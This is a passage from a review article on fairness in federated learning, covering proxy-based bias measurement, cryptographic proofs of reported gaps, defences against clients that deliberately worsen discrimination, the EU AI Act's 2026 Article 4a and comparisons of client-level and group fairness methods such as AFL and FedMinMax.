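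Mistakes that are related to the decision can do the opposite. Suppose the proxy is living in a mostly minority district, and the model approves 40% of applicants in such districts and 60% elsewhere:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| In the minority districts | 20 of 50 approved | 4 of 10 approved |
| Elsewhere | 30 of 50 approved | 54 of 90 approved |
| True approval rate | 50% | 58% |

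The true gap is 8 points, but comparing districts gives 20 because the proxy misses the half of the minority who live elsewhere, whom the model approves more often. A developer cannot tell whether a proxy overstates or understates a gap without knowing the true groups for at least a sample of people.

*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies clients that hold different information about the same people, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau. One trusted client holds the protected attribute, and the server receives only a noisy summary of it. To find features that might act as proxies, each client predicts each of its features from the rest, once with the summary and once without. If the summary improves the prediction, the feature is related to the attribute, and people then decide whether the model may use it. During training,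 the server penalises the model if a person's prediction changes when the attribute is switched and the forbidden features are withheld.

On credit, health and criminal justice data, the share of people whose decision would flip was up to 98% lower with this method than with other methods, with no loss of accuracy. The method does not equalise approval rates between groups, which is a different aim. Its formal privacy guarantee covers only the noisy summary, so the representations and gradients that clients exchange during training could still reveal the attribute.

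A developer can also protect every group above a certain size without using group labels. Pillutla and colleagues' objective lowers the average loss of the worst-off fraction $\theta$ of clients, and it can be applied to individual people instead. If $\theta$ is a fifth, no group that makes up at least a fifth of the population can have a higher average loss than the worst-off fifth of people.

However, this limit can be far above the loss of any real group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a loss of 0.9 and the other 900 have a loss of 0.1. The worst-off fifth has an average loss of 0.5, but a real group of 200 that includes 30 of the high-loss people has an average of 0.22. Training concentrates on the 100 high-loss people, who may have nothing in common except wrong labels. The guarantee does not cover groups smaller than $\theta$.

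### Proving that the reported gap is correct

Clients or a regulator might want proof that the gap was computed correctly. CryptoFair-FL uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each client publishes a commitment, which hides its count but prevents it from changing that count later, and proves that the count lies between zero and its number of records. Others can then check that the total matches the commitments.

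These proofs don't show that the counts are true. A bank that approved 20 of its 100 female applicants could commit to 60, and the proof would pass because 60 is between 0 and 100. Catching this would take a proof that the count came from running the agreed model on the bank's actual records. Even that would not show that the bank had recorded everyone's sex or race correctly.

The computation and traffic are moderate for institutions but impractical for millions of phones. Ali and colleagues report that one check takes 13 seconds with 10 clients, 82 with 50 and 187 with 100. A naive encrypted version took more than 25 hours with 100 clients. To train an image model with 50 clients, FedAvg sent 470 gigabytes, secure aggregation alone 940 and CryptoFair-FL 1,145. Most of the extra traffic therefore comes from hiding the updates, which many federations would want anyway. The paper describes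 its headline overhead of 2.3 times as computational, but the figure matches the ratio of data sent per round.

Ali and colleagues also used the measured gap in training. On intensive-care records divided among 30 simulated hospitals, the demographic parity gap between white and non-white patients fell from 0.231 to 0.031, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.1%. When each hospital corrected its own gap, a gap of 0.142 remained.

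### Clients that worsen discrimination on purpose

A hostile client can train a model that treats two groups very differently but is about as accurate as other clients' models. Defences that look for inaccurate or unusual updates may miss it. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single such client raised the demographic parity gap by up to 90% and FairFed did not contain it.

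Their own defence, Fairis, gives a client less weight the more biased its model is. If client $k$ reports an equal opportunity gap of $\mathcal{F}_k$, its weight is

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - \mathcal{F}_k}{\sum_j (\eta - \mathcal{F}_j)},$$

where $\eta$ is slightly more than 1, so that every client keeps some weight. The server also clips the updates. Otherwise a client could make up for a small weight by sending a very large update. With $\eta = 1.01$, three clients would get these weights:

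| Client | True gap | Weight if all report honestly | Weight if the third reports zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 (hostile) | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The last column shows the method's main weakness, which Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that a hostile client manipulates its training but reports its gap truthfully, though such a client might well lie about its gap too. Proof that the reported gap lies in the right range would not help, because a client could falsely report zero, which is permitted.

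They tested Fairis with one hostile client out of three, at four strengths of attack. An equal share would be 0.333:

| Data | Change in the hostile client's accuracy | Its weight under Fairis |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit records | 1.2 points | 0.268 |
| | 0.5 | 0.198 |
| | 3.8 | 0.152 |
| | 11.1 | 0.048 |
| Adult census records | 5.7 points | 0.343 |
| | 18.3 | 0.335 |
| | 23.8 | 0.336 |
| | 20.1 | 0.183 |

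On the credit records, the second and third attacks would be hard to spot from accuracy, and Fairis cut the attacker's weight by 41% and 54%. On Adult, it gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share in three of four cases, because the honest clients' models were so unfair that the attacker's was hard to distinguish from them. However, all four attacks on Adult changed accuracy by more than 5 points, so an accuracy check might have caught them.

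Reducing the attacker's weight did not reliably make the model fairer for the other clients. On the credit records, the honest clients' gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method, including Fairis. In the strongest attack on those records, FairFed reduced the attacker's weight to zero, which also removes that client's customers from the training. Trivedi and colleagues ran each test only three times, and they say the most important missing experiment is a comparison with FairTrade, which had held up much better than FairFed in the earlier work.

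Fairis also inherits the problem that small local gaps can hide a large global one. The paper includes a computer-checked example in which every client's gap is zero but the gap across all clients is 0.98.

### European law on using sensitive data to check for bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing certain sensitive data, called special categories, unless an exception applies. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the newest rule on the subject, lists the categories: race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank needs only an ordinary legal basis for using personal data to compare men with women, but it also needs an exception to compare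 ethnic groups.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 supplied such an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawmakers adopted on 8 July 2026, moved it from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and widened it. Companies that use high-risk systems, and those that provide or use other AI systems and models, may now also process special categories to detect and correct bias. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and the processing must be strictly necessary. Six conditions apply:

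- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the company applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
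- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the Act that has applied since 2 February 2025, and lawmakers wrote that it should reach back to the Act's start so that companies could prepare. The duty to examine training data for bias starts later, on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. In December 2026 a company may therefore use ethnic data to look for bias under these conditions, but this Act does not yet require it to look.

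Article 4a does not mention federated learning, and the ban on access by other parties could help or hinder its use. A hospital that checks the model on its own patients keeps their data on site. Sending encrypted counts or noisy totals is probably easier to defend than sending a table of individual patients, but it is unclear from the text whether this would be a transfer. The design that Wasif and colleagues propose, in which one client releases a noisy summary of the attribute for others to use, seems harder to reconcile with the ban. Each hospital would also have to be a provider or user of the system to rely on the exception.

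The National Law Review reports that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. They asked lawmakers to allow such processing only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary".

The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on their position on a separate package of data laws, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes as weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org, under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

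## How the three families differ and when they conflict

| | Client selection | Client-level objectives | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | RBCS-F, FairFedCS | AFL, q-FFL | FedMinMax, FairFed |
| Whom it protects | Clients that would rarely take part | Clients that the model serves badly | People who share a protected attribute |
| What it equalises | Participation rates | Local losses, or it lowers the largest one | Approval or error rates, or it lowers the largest group loss |
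| Where in the round it acts | When the server picks clients | When the server weights clients' updates | In local training or in the averaging, or after training has ended |
| What someone must know | Each client's past turns, and often its speed | Each client's loss | Each person's group, at least as totals |
| How it fails | Equal turns can bring very unequal results, and devices that never qualify get nothing | A client with wrong labels or few examples can dominate, and differences between people within a client vanish in its average | Some clients can be badly served, and rates can become equal because the better-off group does worse |

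In their survey, Shi and colleagues think that ranking these notions of fairness is unsuitable because each serves different people. Group fairness protects the model's eventual users, while balanced client selection and similar performance across clients mainly serve the clients. A developer still has to decide what to measure, and a federation can score perfectly on one measure and very badly on another.

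### Two federations that each hide a 30-point difference

Suppose ten identical hospitals each have 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. The shared model is wrong about 10% of the patients in A and 40% of those in B, so it makes 90 + 40 = 130 mistakes among the 1,000 patients at each hospital.

Suppose instead that two hospitals each have 500 patients from each group. The model makes errors on 10% of all patients at hospital 1 and 40% at hospital 2. In both federations, the server picks every hospital equally often.

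| | Identical hospitals | Unequal hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Equal | Equal |
| Error rate by hospital | 13% at all ten | 10% and 40% |
| Error rate by group | 10% and 40% | 25% and 25% |

AFL cannot help group B at the identical hospitals. The hospitals have the same mix of patients, so their local losses are equal under any model. Reweighting them therefore has no effect, and AFL trains the same model as FedAvg. Selection rules cannot help either, since the hospitals are interchangeable. Even if the model were wrong about every patient in group B, each hospital's error rate would be only 19%. Randomly splitting one population among clients, as many experiments do, creates this situation.

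At the unequal hospitals, the gap between the groups is zero within each hospital and across both, so a limit on the gap would change nothing. FedMinMax would change nothing either, because it raises the weight of groups with high losses and the two groups' losses are the same. AFL would move weight to hospital 2. Whether that helps depends on why the model does badly there. If hospital 2 uses a different scanner, the extra weight may teach the model to read that scanner's images, but if hospital 2's labels are wrong, hospital 1's patients will get a worse model and nobody will gain.

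### Which group weights a mixture of clients can produce

Papadaki and colleagues prove when minimax training over clients also solves the minimax problem over groups. They assume that a group's data look the same at every client, so that clients differ only in how many people from each group they have. Client $k$'s loss is then an average of the group losses $L_a$, weighted by the share $p(a \mid k)$ of its people who belong to group $a$:

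$$F_k(w) = \sum_a p(a \mid k)\, L_a(w).$$

Putting this into AFL's objective and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w) = \sum_a \mu_a L_a(w), \qquad \mu_a = \sum_k p(a \mid k)\, \lambda_k .$$

Every mixture of clients thus amounts to some weighting of the groups. The reverse is not true, because some group weightings do not correspond to any mixture of clients. Write $P$ for the table of shares $p(a \mid k)$ and $\Delta$ for the set of all mixtures of clients. The lemma is then

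$$\min_w \max_{\lambda \in \Delta} \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w) \;=\; \min_w \max_{\mu \in P\Delta} \sum_a \mu_a L_a(w).$$

AFL solves the group problem, but its adversary can choose only group weights that a mixture of clients can produce. If those include the weights that solve the unrestricted group problem, AFL's model is also best for the worst-off group.

The losses $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$ from the earlier examples show what the restriction does, if they now belong to groups A and B instead of two clients. The group minimax solution is $w = 0.5$, with half the weight on each group. The table gives AFL's solution for two clients, depending on how many of their people belong to group B:

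| Share of B at the two clients | Weights on B that AFL can reach | AFL's $w$ | Group A's loss | Group B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.1 only | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 10% and 30% | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 10% and 80% | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When group B makes up 10% of one client's data and 30% of the other's, AFL puts all its weight on the second client but still gives group B too small a share, since no mixture of the two clients gives it more than 0.3.

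Papadaki and colleagues describe two simple situations in which the two problems have the same answer. In the first, each group has at least one client made up entirely of its members, so mixtures of clients can produce any group weighting. In the second, a single client has the right group proportions, which here means equal numbers from A and B, whatever the proportions at the other clients. AFL would then put all its weight on that client, and if the client is small, the model could overfit its few examples.

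The lemma also implies that no client can do worse than the worst-off group under FedMinMax, because each client's loss is an average of group losses. But that bound can be much higher than the clients' losses under AFL. When group B makes up 10% of each client's data, each client's loss is 0.09 under AFL and 0.25 under FedMinMax, while group B's loss falls from 0.81 to 0.25.

The lemma's assumption fails at the unequal hospitals, where patients from the same group fare quite differently depending on the hospital. It also fails for most phones. A phone with one owner has data from only one group, as in the favourable situation, but the theorem also requires those data to be typical of the group, and one person's typing is not.

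### The experiments with 40 clients

Papadaki and colleagues tested the lemma with 40 clients in three arrangements. With equal access, every client had every group. With partial access, each client had some of the groups, and with single access, only one. All 40 took part in every round, so selection played no role. The table shows the loss of whichever group did worst, averaged over three runs:

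| Data | Access | FedAvg | AFL | q-FedAvg | TERM | FedMinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Equal | 1.121 | 1.096 | 1.100 | 0.725 | 0.453 |
| | Partial | 1.226 | 1.285 | 1.239 | 0.690 | 0.452 |
| | Single | 1.230 | 0.452 | 1.117 | 0.693 | 0.453 |
| Clothing pictures | Equal | 0.492 | 0.494 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.307 |
| | Partial | 0.464 | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.439 | 0.310 |
| | Single | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.309 |
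| US employment | Equal | 0.486 | 0.470 | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.383 |
| | Partial | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.385 |
| | Single | 0.596 | 0.386 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.384 |

As the lemma predicts, AFL matched FedMinMax on all three datasets when each client held data from only one group, and fell far short of it otherwise. FedMinMax's results hardly depended on how the groups were distributed across clients.

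The mechanism is visible in the group weights on the clothing pictures, where the groups are the ten kinds of clothing and shirts are the hardest. FedMinMax gave shirts a weight between 0.37 and 0.38 in every arrangement. AFL gave them 0.10 with equal access, which is their share of the data, 0.17 with partial access and 0.38 with single access. With partial access, shirts shared their clients with four other kinds. If all five were about equally common there, no mixture of clients could have given shirts more than about 0.2.

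In the partial-access experiment on the Adult dataset, where 20 clients had only men and 20 had only women, AFL did worse than FedAvg for the worst-off group. But it also did worse for the other three groups, so its model had probably trained less. AFL took one step per round, while FedAvg went through each client's data 15 times.

TERM's result on Adult with equal access is also odd. All the clients had nearly the same data, so giving some of them more weight should have changed very little, yet the worst group's loss fell from 1.121 to 0.725. This may be because the method tilted towards hard examples as well as hard clients. If so, TERM's column provides little evidence about client-level fairness.

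The experiments can prove only so much about discrimination because the groups on Adult and the employment data combine a protected attribute with the outcome being predicted. With single access, one client had data only on high-earning women, for example, whereas a real hospital or bank that served one ethnic group would still see both outcomes. AFL followed the same pattern when the groups were nine racial categories alone, where FedMinMax had little to gain. AFL's worst-group loss was 0.555 with equal access, within 0.001 of FedAvg's, and 0.547 with single access, within 0.001 of FedMinMax's.

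The gains came with higher loss for the better-off groups. On the clothing images with equal access, FedMinMax lowered the loss on shirts from 0.492 to 0.307, but it raised the loss on trousers from 0.046 to 0.191 and the average loss over all ten clothing types from 0.170 to 0.218.

### One formula in two families

In the formula $\min_w \max_\lambda \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$, $k$ can index clients or protected groups. When it indexes clients, AFL is a client-level objective. When it indexes protected groups, as in the good-intent fairness of Mohri and colleagues, the same formula is a group fairness objective, and FedMinMax solves this version of the problem.

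This explains why surveys classify AFL differently. Shi and colleagues and Mukhtiar and colleagues define its good-intent fairness in terms of protected groups. Taik and colleagues list AFL among the methods concerned with performance across clients, and Papadaki and colleagues treat it as the standard example of client fairness. Each classification fits some use of the formula. AFL's best-known experiment fits neither description well, because its two domains were people with and without a doctorate, and education is not normally a protected attribute.

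Inconsistent names for similar performance across clients add to the confusion. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) treats it as one of two types of "group fairness", while *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* (2021) calls it "client parity" and keeps it separate from group fairness. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* calls it "client fairness", which sounds almost the same as "client-level fairness", Mukhtiar and colleagues' term for taking part in training.

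A reader can usually tell which kind of fairness a paper addresses by checking what units the maximum or variance is taken over and whether one client can contain several of them. If the units are sexes or races and every client has members of each, good results across clients are almost no evidence of good results across groups.

### Meeting several aims at once

Some aims are easy to combine. When a dozen hospitals all take part in every round, participation is already equal, and the only remaining conflict is between fairness to clients and fairness to groups. A minimum participation rate for each client is harder to combine with the method in *Choose Wisely and Privately*, which narrows the gap between groups by leaving some clients out.

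A direct way to protect clients and groups together is to minimise the largest loss over every pair of a client and a group:

$$\min_w \; \max_{k,a} \; L_{a,k}(w),$$

where $L_{a,k}$ is the average loss on the members of group $a$ at client $k$. This objective would pick up both hidden differences above: the pairs with an error rate of 40% are group B at each identical hospital, and both groups at the second unequal hospital.

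The pairs are small, so their error rates are hard to estimate. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 patients belong to the smallest group. If the true error rate for that group is 40%, an estimate from those 10 patients has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, half the difference the developer wants to find.

Papadaki and colleagues' version of FedMinMax with a separate weight for every pair, described earlier, did slightly worse than ordinary FedMinMax on small photographs when all 40 clients had every kind of object. On the clothing pictures, its worst loss was 0.346, compared with 0.307 for ordinary FedMinMax, but its results varied by about 0.08 between runs, so the difference could be chance. In both tests, the data for each kind of object looked the same at every client, so the extra weights had nothing to correct. The experiments therefore show how the combined objective performs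 when it isn't needed, but not how much it would help at hospitals whose data do differ.

FCFL combines AFL's objective with a limit on each client's own gap, but it does not control the global gap.

Helping the worst-off group can also make clients more equal, even when that is not the goal. In the test where half the clients had only men and half had only women, FedAvg's losses for the four groups imply a loss of about 0.40 for a men's client and 0.20 for a women's client. A client-level method would therefore give more weight to the men's clients, although the worst-off group, high-earning women, was at the women's clients. Under FedMinMax, the two kinds of client had nearly equal losses, about 0.42 and 0.41, because the loss at the women's clients doubled and the men's clients did not improve. This would count as a success if judged only by the spread between clients.

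If no single compromise suits every client, each can choose its own. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* proposes learning each client's whole trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness, so that the client can pick the point it prefers. A hospital could then give up some accuracy for a smaller gap without imposing that choice on others. This works less well for the global gap, which depends on all the clients' choices together.

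### How much research goes into each family

In 2024, *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* searched Google Scholar for works with "Federated" in the title along with a word such as "fair", "bias" or "equal". It found 231 works, of which 213 were articles and the rest mostly surveys, theses and project proposals. Only 47 of the articles (22%) dealt specifically with group fairness, and the earliest dated from 2020.

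Taik and colleagues instead searched the computer-science index DBLP for works up to December 2024. They included journals on networking and economics, and left out duplicates, predatory venues and paywalled papers they could not access. Of their 121 papers, 34% drew on group fairness, 28% concerned performance across clients, 8% concerned participation and 22% covered rewards in proportion to contribution. They describe this last category as almost a third of the papers, but it had only 26. The two counts give different shares for group fairness partly because the researchers searched in different places and sorted papers by hand. Both counts are two years old.

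### Fairness for whom?

Taik and colleagues read each of the 121 papers for its motivation, definition of fairness, the people it was meant to protect, the stage of training it changed and the data it used for testing. They conclude that most of this research improves system metrics without examining who is harmed when the system fails.

One of their complaints is that papers reduce a federation to a server and its clients. When the client is a hospital, patients and doctors bear the consequences, and many papers do not specify whether the aim is to protect the hospital or the patients. The two worked cases above support this complaint, since an error rate of 13% would satisfy all ten identical hospitals but not the patients in group B.

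Taik and colleagues also object to how methods are tested. Researchers often justify a method with an example from medicine or finance, then evaluate it on pictures of clothes or the Adult dataset, split among artificial clients. Among the papers on group fairness, Taik and colleagues found only one that both started from a real federated problem and used real federated data. Among those on performance across clients, only five used data from the field they gave as an example.

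One criticism of rewarding clients by contribution is that it protects the system more than the people it serves. A small clinic with unusual patients may look like a poor contributor and receive a worse model, which would harm its patients. FairFedCS raises a similar concern because it selects clients with better reputations more often, though it never excludes a client entirely.

Finally, they note that most methods change a single stage of training, usually client selection or averaging, and that few papers consider more than one kind of fairness. Those that do mostly study how privacy techniques affect performance and group fairness, rather than how the kinds of fairness affect one another. In their example, several banks train a fraud detector together. Making the model work well overall may favour the largest bank, correcting the gap between groups at each bank may lower overall accuracy,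 and rewarding banks for their contribution may disadvantage a bank that mainly serves a minority.

Taik and colleagues propose starting from harms instead. For each stage, from defining the task to deploying the model, a developer would ask who could suffer, through what error or exclusion, and which definition of fairness addresses it. They distinguish five kinds of harm:

- worse service, such as a diagnostic model that fails at some hospitals
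- unfair allocation, such as refused loans in regions with little data
- stereotyping or marginalising a group
- uneven privacy protection, or accuracy that falls most for small clients when the developer adds noise
- damage to reputation, as when the server takes an honest client with unusual data for an attacker.

They also want the people affected to help define the task and judge the risks.

Defenders of simple measures can answer some of these criticisms well. The server can use a loss or a gap to weight an update, but it cannot use a list of harms. Other researchers can also check claims made in numbers, and a developer who had to report error rates by client and by group would find the problem in both worked cases without any wider inquiry. Artificial clients are useful too because, as Taik and colleagues acknowledge, they offer reproducibility and control. Papadaki and colleagues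 could show why AFL fails some groups only because they could divide the same data among 40 clients in three different ways, which nobody can do with the patients of real hospitals.

Taik and colleagues also do not test the proposal in a working federation, so there is no evidence yet that using it would produce a fairer model than carefully measuring several gaps. They acknowledge that their sorting of papers involved interpretation and that they focused on clients that hold the same kind of information about different people.

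These replies do not answer the complaint about evidence. A controlled experiment can show that a method does what its formula specifies, but it cannot show that the formula matches what patients or borrowers need, or that the method still works when hospitals record data differently and drop out. Someone also has to decide that group B matters before anyone calculates its error rate, and at the identical hospitals, the numbers that the server normally collects would give no reason to check.
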